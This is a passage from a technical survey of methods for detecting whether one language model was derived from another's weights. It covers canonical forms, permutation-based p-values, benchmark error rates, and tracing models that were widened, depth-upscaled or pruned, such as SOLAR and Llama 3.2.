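Sorting by length is as fragile as sorting by outgoing weight. Gate columns with lengths of 1.000 and 1.001 trade places if an update lengthens the first by 0.002.

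In a real layer, small changes to the weights often change the order of columns sorted by length. If the 14,336 gate columns of a Llama 3 8B layer had lengths spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, neighbours in the sorted order would differ by about 0.00007, so lengthening one column by 0.01 would move it past about 140 others. Kutomanov finds the same weakness in sorting by weights, by biases or by how often each neuron is active.

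If a nearly dead neuron's up column contains little except rounding noise, scaling the column to length 1 makes the noise look like a real direction. Balancing avoids this as long as the down row is small too. An examiner should remove these neurons first, as for a completeness check.

Eigenvectors are worse, because when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can mix channels instead of swapping them. For example, the symmetric matrix diag(2, 1.99) has eigenvectors along the two axes. If both off-diagonal entries increase by 0.01, the new eigenvectors make an angle θ with the axes, where tan 2θ = 2 · 0.01/(2 − 1.99) = 2, so θ is about 32 degrees. The eigenvalues move only to about 2.006 and 1.984. Comparing spectra would therefore show little difference, while a canonical form built on the eigenvectors would change substantially.

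The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about perturbed matrices, gives the general rule. In one common version, if a symmetric matrix changes by Δ, each eigenvector turns by an angle θ with

sin θ ≤ 2‖Δ‖ / gap,

where ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of Δ and the gap is the distance from that eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other one. With diag(2, 1) in the example, the gap is 1 and the same change turns the eigenvectors by only 0.6 degrees. But the residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 channels. If the eigenvalues of EᵀE ran evenly from 1 to 2, neighbours would be 0.00024 apart, and an off-diagonal change of that size between two neighbours would be enough to turn them by 32 degrees.

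This makes step 2 the weakest part. A rotated residual basis changes every matrix in the model, while a sorting error in one MLP affects only that MLP. One remedy is to treat eigenvectors with close eigenvalues as a block and compare only the subspace they span. This subspace is stable if a wide gap separates the block's eigenvalues from the rest, but the examiner can no longer compare individual weights inside the block.

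Attention heads can be put into a canonical form without using singular values. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026) reduces a matrix until its first block is the identity. For an attention head, this means taking the first d_v columns of W_O as a square matrix B and storing B⁻¹W_O and W_VB. The form is unique and doesn't require sorting or choosing signs, so close singular values don't cause problems. However, the method fails if B has no inverse, and if B is close to non-invertible, B⁻¹ magnifies small changes.

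### No continuous canonical form exists

No sorting rule can remove the jumps altogether. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that there is no continuous rule for putting two or more vectors into a canonical order when each vector has at least two coordinates.

An example with two neurons shows why. Suppose their weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the rule puts (1, 0) first. If both vectors rotate together gradually through 180 degrees, they never meet, so a continuous rule must keep the same neuron first. That neuron's weights are now (−1, 0). But the network has the same two weight vectors as at the start, so the rule should still put (1, 0) first.

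The argument doesn't apply to plain numbers, because two numbers can't pass each other without being equal at some moment. Sorting a list of lengths is therefore continuous, but rearranging whole columns by length isn't.

Dym and colleagues prove that n vectors in d dimensions that can be rotated or reflected together have no continuous canonical form when n is larger than d. An embedding matrix nearly always has more tokens than channels, so this result applies to the residual stream. A canonical form can still be smooth away from ties, but a model with thousands of neurons per layer and thousands of channels is always close to some ties.

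### Weighted frames

Dym and colleagues' answer is to use several versions of the input at once, with weights that fade out near a tie. They call this a weighted frame. For reordering, it works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of directions a₁, a₂, and so on.
2. For each direction, sort the neurons by the dot product of their weights with it.
3. Give each order a weight proportional to the smallest difference between any two of its dot products.
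4. Compute the desired feature on every sorted version and take the weighted average.

Take two neurons with the weights (1.000, 0) and (1.001, 5). They differ by 0.001 in the first coordinate and by 5 in the second. An average that weights each sorting order in proportion to these differences gives the order by first coordinate 0.02% of the total weight. If an update reverses that order, its weight is zero at the swap, so the average doesn't jump.

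The method needs n(d − 1) directions to cover every set of n distinct vectors in d dimensions, and Dym and colleagues prove that no smaller number is enough. One gate matrix of Llama 3 8B would need about 59 million orders, one per direction. The construction by Dym and colleagues for rotations and reflections would need more than 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions for a residual stream of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000.

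Random sampling makes the reordering version practical to compute. Dym and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in random order and trained a small network to recognise the digits. Accuracy was 25.5% with the points left in random order and 85.6% with the points sorted from left to right. A weighted frame reached 75.5% with one sampled order at test time, 85.6% with five and 88.4% with 25. This shows that continuity helps, but not that the method would work on a language model, whose neurons have thousands of weights and are much more complex than points in a plane. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) likewise allows a set of forms per input, because for some inputs no single form can satisfy the required symmetry.

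### Networks that take weights as input

Researchers who train networks to predict properties such as accuracy from another network's weights face the same problem. Many of them design the predicting network so that neuron order doesn't affect its output, instead of sorting the neurons first. For example, the network can apply the same calculation to every neuron and average the results. Because nothing is sorted, a small weight change can't make the output jump by swapping two nearly tied neurons.

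A recent example, the Universal Weight Encoder from *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026), groups matrix rows and columns that must be reordered together and passes information between the groups. The smallest GPT-2 has 301 such groups, compared with 56,064 separate channels and neurons. Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 small image transformers with 100 architectures and tested how well the encoder ranked networks of the same architecture by loss. On architectures that weren't in its training set, its rank correlation with the true order was 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier method. On architectures larger than any in its training set, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.58.

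The encoder accounts for reorderings but not for rotations. The software that prepares its input rejects models with RoPE, so the encoder can't yet process a Llama model. Ranking networks by loss is also a different task from recognising a copy.

*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* proves that the main designs for these networks can approximate any continuous feature that doesn't depend on neuron order, provided that no two neurons in a layer have the same bias. Llama's MLPs have no biases, so they don't meet this condition as stated, but according to the paper, other ways of telling neurons apart also work.

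Han and colleagues took the opposite approach for LoRA adapters, putting each adapter into canonical form with a singular value decomposition and feeding the result to an ordinary transformer. They tested the transformer on adapters for an image generator, where the task was to predict which facial attributes were in the training photos. Its average F1 score across the attributes was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for a network with the symmetry built in and at most 15.6% for networks that read the stored matrices directly.

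This is the best evidence that canonical forms can work in practice, but adapters are an easy case. They have only a few singular values per matrix, so near-ties are rarer, and adapters for one base model already use the same residual coordinates. An examiner looking for the same adapter published under two names could use the method without changes.

### Canonical forms, invariants and alignment compared

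Some methods lie between a canonical form and pairwise alignment. *Geometric Flow Models* aligns every network in a collection to one reference network. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) aligns the networks to their average, recomputes the average and repeats until the neuron orders stop changing. A catalogue of 10,000 models needs 10,000 alignments per round. The results are stable for models related to the reference. If two models are related to each other but not to the reference, both alignments are close to arbitrary, and the two models may end up with their neurons in different orders.

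| | Invariants | Pairwise alignment | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small weight change | small for singular values and product entries | small while correct pairs clearly score highest | can be large near a tie |
| Work for N models | N computations, then quick comparisons | up to N(N − 1)/2 alignments | N computations, then quick comparisons |
| Information kept | part of the weights' content | all weights, plus a map between neurons | all weights, apart from the symmetries removed |

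Alignment is more stable than sorting because it uses more of each neuron's weights. Two gate columns with lengths 1.000 and 1.001 are nearly tied when sorted by length. But if they point in unrelated directions, their cosine similarity is near zero, so a solver that compares all 4,096 entries won't mismatch them.

A mismatch between two models' canonical forms is weak evidence that the models are independent, because a single swapped pair of eigenvalues can cause it. A close match across many layers is much stronger evidence of common descent, because unrelated models would not be expected to agree entry by entry after sorting. Invariants are still the better index for a catalogue that has to find fine-tuned copies.

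## Deciding whether a similarity could be chance

A similarity score means little until the examiner knows how unrelated models score on the same measure. When Zeng and colleagues compared independent models with about 7 billion parameters, the average similarity was 42% under REEF and 0.5% under AWM. A score of 40% would therefore be unremarkable under REEF but very strong evidence of derivation under AWM.

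The null hypothesis is that the two models are independent. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the models are independent, which also depends on how plausible copying was before the test. Over many independent pairs, valid p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall below 0.05 and 1% fall below 0.01. It is hard to find out which scores chance can produce, because training a large model a thousand times is too expensive.

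### Exact p-values from shuffled copies

Zhu and colleagues avoid retraining by using the reordering symmetry of MLP neurons:

1. A developer draws the starting weights of all neurons in a layer from the same distribution, so every order of those neurons was equally likely.
2. Ordinary training ignores a neuron's position. With gradient descent or Adam, training from a shuffled start gives the same finished model with its neurons shuffled.
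3. Every shuffled copy of the finished base model is therefore a model that the developer was equally likely to get.
4. If the suspect is independent of the base model, its similarity to the real base model is equally likely to rank anywhere among its similarities to the shuffled copies.

The examiner makes T shuffled copies of the base model and counts how many resemble the suspect more closely than the original does, breaking ties at random. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by T + 1. With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

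This works with any similarity score, because a poor score only makes copied models harder to detect. Earlier research found the plain distance between two models' weights unreliable, since some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues got correct results from the same distance by comparing it with the distances to shuffled copies.

Smaller p-values need more copies, so a faster test uses a formula instead. It matches the two models' neurons by their up columns, using an assignment solver, and measures how closely the resulting order follows the stored order. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For independent models, the solver is equally likely to return any order, so a standard formula converts the correlation into a p-value. An MLP in Llama-2 7B has 11,008 neurons. If only 5% of them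 match their counterparts and the rest match at random, the correlation is about 0.05 and the p-value is about 8 × 10⁻⁸.

Neurons in one layer can change order without affecting any other layer, so the layers give independent p-values. Fisher's method combines these p-values using their product. If each of a model's 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own, the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

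### When the assumptions fail

The protection against false positives depends only on how the base model was made, so an accuser doesn't have to trust the suspect's developer. The base model's training must treat neurons alike. A learning rate that depended on a neuron's position would break this condition, as would sorting the neurons after training. If both developers sorted their neurons by how often they were active, two independent models could have similar orders. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is harmless as long as it favours no position.

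Reordering the suspect's neurons after fine-tuning causes the opposite problem. The shuffle moves neurons according to their positions, so the suspect's training, with the shuffle included, no longer treats them alike. The p-value is still valid, but it is no longer small for copies. The up-column test gave p-values between 0.52 and 0.77 on the three disguised Llama-2 models that Zhu and colleagues had used against HuRef. A high p-value from this test is therefore no evidence of independence if someone may have disguised the model. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

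### Results on 21 models

The main experiment used 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. According to public documentation, 69 pairs had a common ancestor and 141 were independent. The up-column test gave every related pair a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that 64-bit arithmetic handles at full precision. One of these pairs was Llama-2 7B and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's original training. The distance test used 99 shuffled copies, so its lowest possible p-value was 0.01, which it gave for the related pairs. Independent pairs gave evenly spread p-values, such as 0.60 for Llama-2 7B and the original LLaMA 7B.

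Comparing next-token probabilities did not separate the models derived from Llama-2 7B from the independent ones. CodeLlama is derived from Llama-2 7B, but its predictions differed more from Llama-2 7B's than those of the independent models LLaMA 7B and Amber did.

Zhu and colleagues also tested larger models. They compared Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that leaked from the company Mistral, with Llama-2 70B and got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. When they compared Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained separately, with Llama-2 70B, the p-value was 0.57.

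### Matching the same neurons twice

For disguised models, Zhu and colleagues use a robust test that no longer relies on the stored order of the neurons. It runs the same text through both models and matches the neurons of a gated MLP twice, once by their gate values xG and once by their up values xU. It then computes the rank correlation between the two matchings.

Suppose a copier moves neuron 1 to position 3. Its gate column and up column have to move together, so both matchings pair the base model's neuron 1 with the suspect's neuron 3. The matchings agree no matter how the copier shuffles the layer. For independent models, each matching should be close to arbitrary, and there is no obvious reason for them to agree. Rotating the residual stream does not change these values.

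The three disguised models that the up-column test had missed all scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ on the robust test, as did all 69 related pairs. Scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, both for single layers and after combining layers.

A copier can use the rescaling symmetry to evade the published version of the test. Multiplying every up column and every down row by −1 leaves the outputs unchanged, but each neuron's up values then have a cosine similarity of about −1 with those of its true partner, so the solver doesn't pair them. The gate matching is still correct, so the two matchings no longer agree. Using the absolute value of the similarity for the up matching should fix this.

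Models without a gated MLP need an extra step. Zhu and colleagues train a gated MLP to imitate the first MLP of each model, then apply the test to the two imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor scored 0.36.

### Two OLMo models and the retrained layers

Two independent models might match because their developers used the same training recipe. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the open OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data.

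| Training tokens | Up-column test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.027 |

They read the results as showing no false positives. One value of 0.027 among four isn't alarming, but the robust score fell at every checkpoint. Because 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training, the experiment can't rule out that longer training on the same data would push the score lower. The even scores of the 141 independent pairs are somewhat reassuring, since those models had finished training, though not all on the same data.

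To simulate a determined attempt to disguise a copied model, Zhu and colleagues also took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama-2 7B, and replaced one of its MLPs with a randomly initialised MLP of twice the width. They trained the new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs, and repeated this for each of the 32 layers. Compared with the original Llama-2 7B layers, all but one of the retrained layers scored between 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The exception was layer 31, which scored about 10⁻²⁶ and whose new MLP had learned the old one's outputs poorly.

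Retraining a layer to compute the same function largely restored the same neurons. This fits the identifiability results, in which a layer's function determines its weights up to symmetries. It also means a copier can't easily evade the test by replacing MLPs one at a time.

### Why the robust score is not a proven p-value

The proof for the simpler tests relies on shuffling the base model. It doesn't work for this test because shuffling reorders the gate and up matchings in the same way, so every shuffled copy has the same score as the original. A proof for this test would have to show that the two matchings are unrelated when the models are independent, which might not be true. If training gives both branches of a neuron related functions, a neuron that responds to dates in one model could match a date neuron in another model on both branches, even if the models share no weights.

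The retrained MLPs scored as low as copies, even though each started from its own random weights and so counts as independent under the definition used so far. A low score can therefore come from close imitation of a layer as well as from inherited weights. In practice, such imitation requires the original layer or its internal inputs and outputs, so a low score is still good evidence that the developer had the base model. An independent student trained only on a teacher's text has much less to imitate.

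Testing on known pairs can't replace a proof for very small p-values. Among 141 independent pairs, about seven should have p-values below 0.05, and an examiner can check that. But a sample this small can't show whether p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ occur only once in ten billion independent pairs. The sample is also effectively smaller than 141, because the 21 models descend from only a handful of separately trained bases, which form fewer than 30 combinations.

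### Error rates on two benchmarks

Most fingerprinting methods don't produce a p-value, so researchers measure the methods' error rates on pairs of models with known histories. To find the detection rate at 1% false positives, they set a threshold that at most 1% of unrelated pairs exceed, then calculate the share of related pairs that score above it.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs. AWM compares query and key weights after undoing reorderings and sign flips. Zhang and Goldstein tested MDIR on LeaFBench, a public benchmark from 2025. MDIR looks for a permutation in the rotation between two embeddings. Both comparisons include HuRef, REEF and Intrinsic Fingerprint, which tracks how the spread of attention weights varies across layers.

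| Method | Detection rate on AWM's pairs | Detection rate on LeaFBench |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | – |
| MDIR | – | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Intrinsic Fingerprint | 0.750 | 0.992 |
| REEF | 0.300 | 0.634 |

The same method can look much better on one benchmark than on the other, mostly because the benchmarks include different kinds of related pairs, and some kinds are harder to detect. AWM's 60 pairs cover six kinds of modification, with ten pairs of each. HuRef detected all the ordinary fine-tunes but only half of the models with long further training. REEF detected all the ordinary fine-tunes but none of the pruned models, the models extended to images or sound, or the mixture-of-experts models built from dense ones.

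The two benchmarks give little evidence about how well a method detects disguised copies. Zhang and Goldstein note that none of the LeaFBench models has transformed attention weights, and AWM's 60 related pairs are public models that developers modified for ordinary reasons. A perfect detection rate on such pairs doesn't show that a method would detect a copy disguised by rotating the residual stream, and AWM would probably miss one.

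### How many unrelated models stand behind a 1% rate

AWM's benchmark has only 90 unrelated pairs, so a 1% false-positive rate means no false positives at all, with the threshold placed just above the highest unrelated score. This doesn't show that the true rate is as low as 1%, because a true rate of 3.3% would still produce no false positives in 90 independent pairs 5% of the time.

The 90 pairs are not independent, because they share models. They come from ten models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, each paired with every other model of its size. Only ten pairs can be chosen without using a model twice. With ten independent pairs, a method with a 26% false-positive rate would still produce no false positives 5% of the time. The effective sample size is between 10 and 90. To support a false-positive rate below 1% with 95% confidence, an examiner would need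 299 independent pairs without a false positive, which would take 598 separately trained models if no model appears twice.

Counting errors ignores how far apart the scores are. The highest AWM score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%, while most ordinary fine-tunes scored above 99%. Few people would doubt a match that strong because the sample was small. But the weakest related pair, a heavily pruned Llama model, works out at only about 4%, and for a suspect with a score like that, the number of unrelated models tested matters a great deal. Zeng and colleagues also express scores as standard deviations above the unrelated average, with a maximum of 355. This measures the size of the gap, but 90 scores are too few to establish how rarely such a gap would occur by chance.

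Thakur and Khoury compare the base model with n independent models and call a suspect related if it scores higher than all of them. If the suspect is in fact independent and comparable to those n models, the chance of wrongly calling it related is at most 1/(n + 1). Their study of Llama-2 7B used seven independent models, so the p-value can't be below 1/8, even for CodeLlama, whose score was hundreds of times the highest independent score. They also warn that descendants of one base don't count as separate samples, so the effective sample size is the number of independent bases.

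Wu and colleagues apply the same principle to their TokenPrint method, which compares the vocabulary items that models favour. To test whether related models score higher, they shuffle the family labels of whole models instead of treating each pair as a separate observation. The difference was still significant (p < 10⁻⁴). A random related pair outscored a random unrelated pair 85.9% of the time, and this figure ranged from 82.0% to 90.3% when they left out one family at a time. Researchers could easily report such a range for weight-based benchmarks too, to show how much a result depends on any one family.

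### Thresholds and calibrated probabilities

A threshold chosen on the test pairs makes a method look better than it is, because it is fitted to chance features of those pairs. GhostSpec's published thresholds have this problem. An examiner can avoid it by setting the threshold on one group of model families and measuring errors on another. Zhang and Goldstein fixed MDIR's threshold in advance from its formula for p. On LeaFBench, any threshold from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gave the same classifications. The formula is only approximate for trained embeddings, but a very strict threshold allows for the error and has little downside.

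*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a public tool that combines four similarity measures into a single probability of descent. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and gives no verdict between 0.50 and 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs and found no false positives. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. They describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty on these data, but the 0.66 falls inside it, so the tool would have given no verdict on at least one unrelated pair. They ask readers to take the result as "no errors at this scale".

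The probabilities are less trustworthy than the ranking. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the formula to artificial pairs they had generated, and 13 real related pairs are too few to check whether pairs that score 0.94 are related 94% of the time. Even a well-fitted probability would depend on how common copies were among the pairs used for fitting. An examiner who screens thousands of unremarkable models should expect a larger share of matches to be false than one who investigates a few suspects.

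Searching through many possible base models also raises the chance of a false match. The tool's database holds 37 of them. If each comparison had a 1% false-positive rate and the errors were independent, an unrelated model would match at least one base 31% of the time. The usual correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons, which here requires a p-value below about 0.0003. The exact tests can easily reach that level, but a comparison with seven independent models can't.

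Larger sets of unrelated pairs are possible. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier test based on models' outputs on 160 fine-tunes from 16 families. It matched 91.25% of the fine-tunes to their true base models and gave one false positive in 2,400 unrelated comparisons, a rate of about 0.04%. These comparisons also overlap, because they pair each fine-tune with the base models of the 15 other families, so the 2,400 results involve only 16 separate bases.

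### Shared starting weights and shared data

An examiner also needs to know which kind of relationship a small p-value indicates. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds (the numbers from which software generates the starting weights) and two datasets. This separates the effects of starting weights from those of data. One dataset contained 12 billion tokens of general web text and the other 4.6 billion tokens of mathematical text. The training settings were otherwise the same.

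| What the two models shared | Pairs | Match between embedding channels |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 2 | clear |
| Data only | 2 | not significant |
| Neither | 2 | not significant |

The attention weights of models with different seeds did show some similar block patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein attribute to similar learned features. The experiment is small, but the OLMo comparison of 7-billion-parameter models supports the same conclusion, at least early in training.

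A match shows that two models had common starting weights, but it does not necessarily show that one developer copied another's trained model. Public training code often includes a default seed, so two developers who use the same code, architecture and seed could begin with identical random weights. These tests would then link their models even though neither developer copied the other. If an examiner can regenerate the starting weights from the seed, subtracting them from both models leaves only the changes made by training. A copy should share many of those changes with its base model, while two models that share only a seed should have far fewer in common.

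## Tracing models that were widened, deepened or pruned

Most of the comparisons so far need two models of the same shape, but a copier can also add or remove neurons, channels or layers. Some additions leave the output exactly the same, as a symmetry does. Repeating trained layers or pruning a model changes its output, and the copier then has to retrain it to repair the damage.

### Splitting a neuron

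*Net2Net* (2015) introduced two ways to enlarge a trained network without changing its function, so that a developer can keep training it instead of training a larger one from scratch. One is to copy a neuron and divide its outgoing weights among the copies. In the earlier ReLU network, the neuron with incoming weights (1, 3) and outgoing weight 4 contributes 4 · 6 = 24 on the input (3, 1). Two copies with outgoing weights of 2 contribute 12 each, so the total is still 24. The Net2Net formula, as *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) gives it, divides the weights equally, but outgoing weights of 1 and 3 would also give 24.

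*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) reports that, for an activation with no special properties, there is only one other exact way to add neurons. The new neurons share the same incoming weights, which can be anything, and their outgoing weights cancel, as in a reducible network.

A gated MLP gives the copier slightly more freedom to vary the copies. They need the same gate column g, but their up columns can differ. If the original up column is u, one copy can use u/2 + v and the other u/2 − v, with the original down row in both. The v terms cancel for any v. An examiner should therefore look first for repeated gate columns, which remain identical to each other after reordering or rotation.

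### Widening the residual stream

The residual stream is harder to widen because normalisation depends on all the channels. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023) adds channels that always contain zero. The matrices that write to the stream get columns of zeros, and the matrices that read from it get new rows, which can contain any numbers because they only multiply zeros.

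RMSNorm then averages over more channels. The vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, but (1, 7, 0, 0) has one of about 3.54, so the normalised values are too large by a factor of √2. Multiplying the gains by 0.707 corrects this, if the copier also halves the small constant under the square root. LayerNorm is harder to correct for because the extra zeros also change the mean from 4 to 2, and subtracting it turns the new channels into −2. A copier would have to convert the model to RMSNorm first.

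Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems in *Scaling Smart* with HyperCloning, a method that repeats the whole stream. It turns (1, 7) into (1, 7, 1, 7), which has the same mean and root mean square, so the gains only need to be repeated. When the input and output dimensions of a matrix W both double, the new matrix consists of four blocks, each equal to W/2. For example, the column (1, 2) applied to the normalised vector (0.2, 1.4) gives 3, as does the column (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) applied to (0.2, 1.4, 0.2, 1.4).

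The blocks can differ. A copier can add random noise to the upper half of the matrix and subtract the same noise from the lower half, and the noise cancels because the two halves of the input are identical. A copier can also put W in two diagonal blocks and zeros in the others. An examiner can undo all of these by adding the upper half of the matrix to the lower half, which gives W twice, side by side.

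Widening an attention head also changes its scores. Repeating every entry of the query and key vectors doubles their dot product, but the divisor √d_k grows by a factor of √2, so the queries must be multiplied by 1/√2 to keep the scores the same. The position embedding has to be repeated too. With RoPE, each rotation speed then occurs twice in a head, whereas an ordinary head of that width has a different speed for each plane, so the change would be visible in the model's code. Adding copies of whole heads avoids both complications.

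Later methods mostly vary this copying and rescaling. The bert2BERT method applied it to BERT-style transformers in 2021, and *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) adds a little noise so that the copies don't start out identical. Wang, Su and colleagues (2023) report in *LEMON* that starting from an expanded model cut training computation by 56.7% for vision transformers and 33.2% for BERT. LiGO, discussed in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026), learns a linear map from the small model's weights to the large one's. A new neuron in a model expanded with LiGO can be a mixture of several old ones, so an examiner shouldn't expect exact duplicates.

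### Adding a layer that does nothing

The other method in *Net2Net* inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. This works with ReLU, because applying ReLU a second time has no effect. It fails with sigmoid and would also fail with GELU or SiLU.

Pre-norm transformers don't need this trick. Each step adds its result to the stream, so a new layer with W_O = 0 and D = 0 adds nothing, whatever its other matrices contain. These zeros don't last. The first training update changes W_O, but the other attention matrices receive no gradient until W_O is no longer zero. (If W_V were zero too, neither matrix would ever receive a gradient.)

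An added layer may therefore remain weaker than its neighbours for some time. An examiner should measure this through the products W_VW_O and UD, which rescaling doesn't change. Weakness is only a hint that a layer was added, since ordinary training might also produce it. The hint is stronger if the layer's remaining matrices closely resemble those of an adjacent layer, because developers may fill a new layer by copying a neighbour.

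### How training wears the traces away

Exact widening leaves traces in the enlarged model that an examiner can look for without the base model. Gate columns repeat, and matrices have less than full rank. When HyperCloning doubles both sides of a matrix without adding noise, at least half of the singular values are zero. Rotation preserves these zeros, but noise can remove them because it generally gives the matrix full rank.

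How long the duplicates last depends on how the developer trains the larger model. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, show that exact copies with equal outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical under both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser. This remains true whether the developer resets the optimiser's running averages for all the weights or copies those averages along with the weights. Yu and colleagues therefore reset the averages only for the new weights and temporarily raise their learning rate by 30%. Splitting the outgoing weights unevenly also helps separate the copies, because the gradients of their incoming weights then differ in size, although Adam largely cancels this difference at first.

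Samragh and colleagues found that the copies diverged without any such intervention. In models from the OPT, Pythia and OLMo families, the cosine similarity between the two halves of cloned matrices started at 1 and fell during training in most layers, which they attribute to random operations such as dropout. Half of the singular values in the cloned OLMo matrices were zero at the start, but after training on about 250 billion tokens, the spectra resembled those of a model that had started from random weights. The two papers are compatible, since dropout can give two copies different gradients. Together, their results mean that we can't use the number of surviving duplicates to tell when a model was expanded.

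Training can also make duplicated columns hard to recognize as copies of each other while they still match the base model. Suppose training adds a change to each copy that is r times as long as the original column, and the changes are at right angles to the column and to each other. The similarity between two copies is then 1/(1 + r²), while each copy's similarity to the base column is 1/√(1 + r²). At r = 3, these are 0.10 and 0.32. Unrelated columns can reach a similarity of about 0.09, so the match between copies would barely stand out, but the match with the base model would remain clear.

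Traces of widening don't by themselves show that anyone copied a model, because developers also widen their own models. Yu and colleagues doubled the width of a mixture-of-experts model halfway through a run of 200 billion tokens, which saved 20% to 35% of the computation compared with training at the larger width throughout. But the traces contradict a developer's claim that a model had its full width from the start, even if the examiner has never seen the smaller model.

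### Matching models of different widths

If the suspect model has fewer neurons than the base model, the similarity matrix S is rectangular. The assignment solver matches each of the suspect's neurons to a different base neuron and leaves the extra base neurons unmatched. Zhu and colleagues get the same effect by padding the smaller model with zero activations until both models have the same number of neurons, after which their robust test works as before.

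One-to-one matching works poorly when the suspect is wider, because it can pair each base neuron with only one of its copies. The examiner should instead match each suspect neuron to its most similar base neuron and check whether several match the same one. If the copier mixed or split the up columns, comparing gate values is safer.

The fitted map between the residual streams also becomes rectangular. For embeddings E and E′ with widths d and d′, the examiner computes the polar factor of the d × d′ matrix EᵀE′. If pruning kept some channels and deleted the rest, this factor should be close to a matrix with a single 1 for each surviving channel. HyperCloning gives E′ = [E, E], so the polar factor is [I, I]/√2. Each base channel matches two suspect channels, with an entry of 0.707 for each, so a plot of the matrix shows two diagonal lines.

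### Layer tables and SOLAR

When two models have different numbers of layers, the examiner can compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and put the scores in a table. A copied run of layers appears as a diagonal line. Skipped layers break the line, and repeated layers start a second one.

Zhang and Goldstein build this table from the attention value matrices. They use the rotation fitted on the embeddings to put both models' matrices in the same stream coordinates. For each pair of layers, they then solve for the rotation that remains between the two value matrices and test whether it is close to a permutation.

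The main example is SOLAR 10.7B, which has 48 layers. The table showed that these are the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's technical report describes. Mistral has only 32 layers, so layers 9 to 24 occur twice. This kind of depth upscaling changes the model's function because the second copy of layer 9 receives the output of layer 24 instead of layer 8. The model therefore needs further training, which can restore its performance because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

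A method that looks for one ordered path through the table, as GhostSpec does, would miss the repetition. It could match Mistral's layers 1 to 24 with SOLAR's first 24 layers, then Mistral's last eight with SOLAR's last eight. Every Mistral layer would have a perfect match, but 16 SOLAR layers would remain unmatched, as if they were new. Path alignment can help decide whether two models are related, but reconstructing how someone assembled the larger one requires the full table.

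Activation-based methods gave less precise results. REEF's layer table for SOLAR was blurred. Liu and colleagues got a CKA of 0.32 between SOLAR and Mistral 7B, and 0.574 with their own method, FNF, which they count as a detection. But two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes scored almost as high, so the score alone hardly distinguishes inherited layers from a shared training recipe.

### Pruned Llama models

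Pruning removes weights that the model was using, so it also changes the function the model computes. To trace Meta's pruned Llama 3.2 models back to Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues compared the MLPs of every pair of layers, one from each model, and counted a pair as a match when its robust score was below 10⁻⁴. All 28 layers of the 3B model had a match in the 8B model. Only layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model, which are evenly spaced, had none. The comparison covered 32 × 28 = 896 pairs, so if the scores behaved like p-values, we would expect about 0.09 matches by chance at this threshold.

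Two methods that use different weights have mapped the layers of the 1B model to those of the 8B model, so their results can be checked against each other. Zhang and Goldstein matched all 16 layers using the attention values. Zhu and colleagues used the MLPs and matched 13, all in agreement with Zhang and Goldstein's map. In that map, the three layers they missed correspond to layers 24, 27 and 30 of the 8B model. A layer can therefore be inherited even if it has no match at a fixed threshold.

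Zhu and colleagues mapped three other pruned models. The two Sheared-LLaMA models come from Llama-2 7B, and Minitron-4B-Depth comes from Llama 3.1 8B. The table counts layers from 1.

| Suspect model | Layers | Base model | Matching base layers, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 48 | Mistral 7B | 1–24, then 9–32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | Llama 3.1 8B | all except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30–32 |
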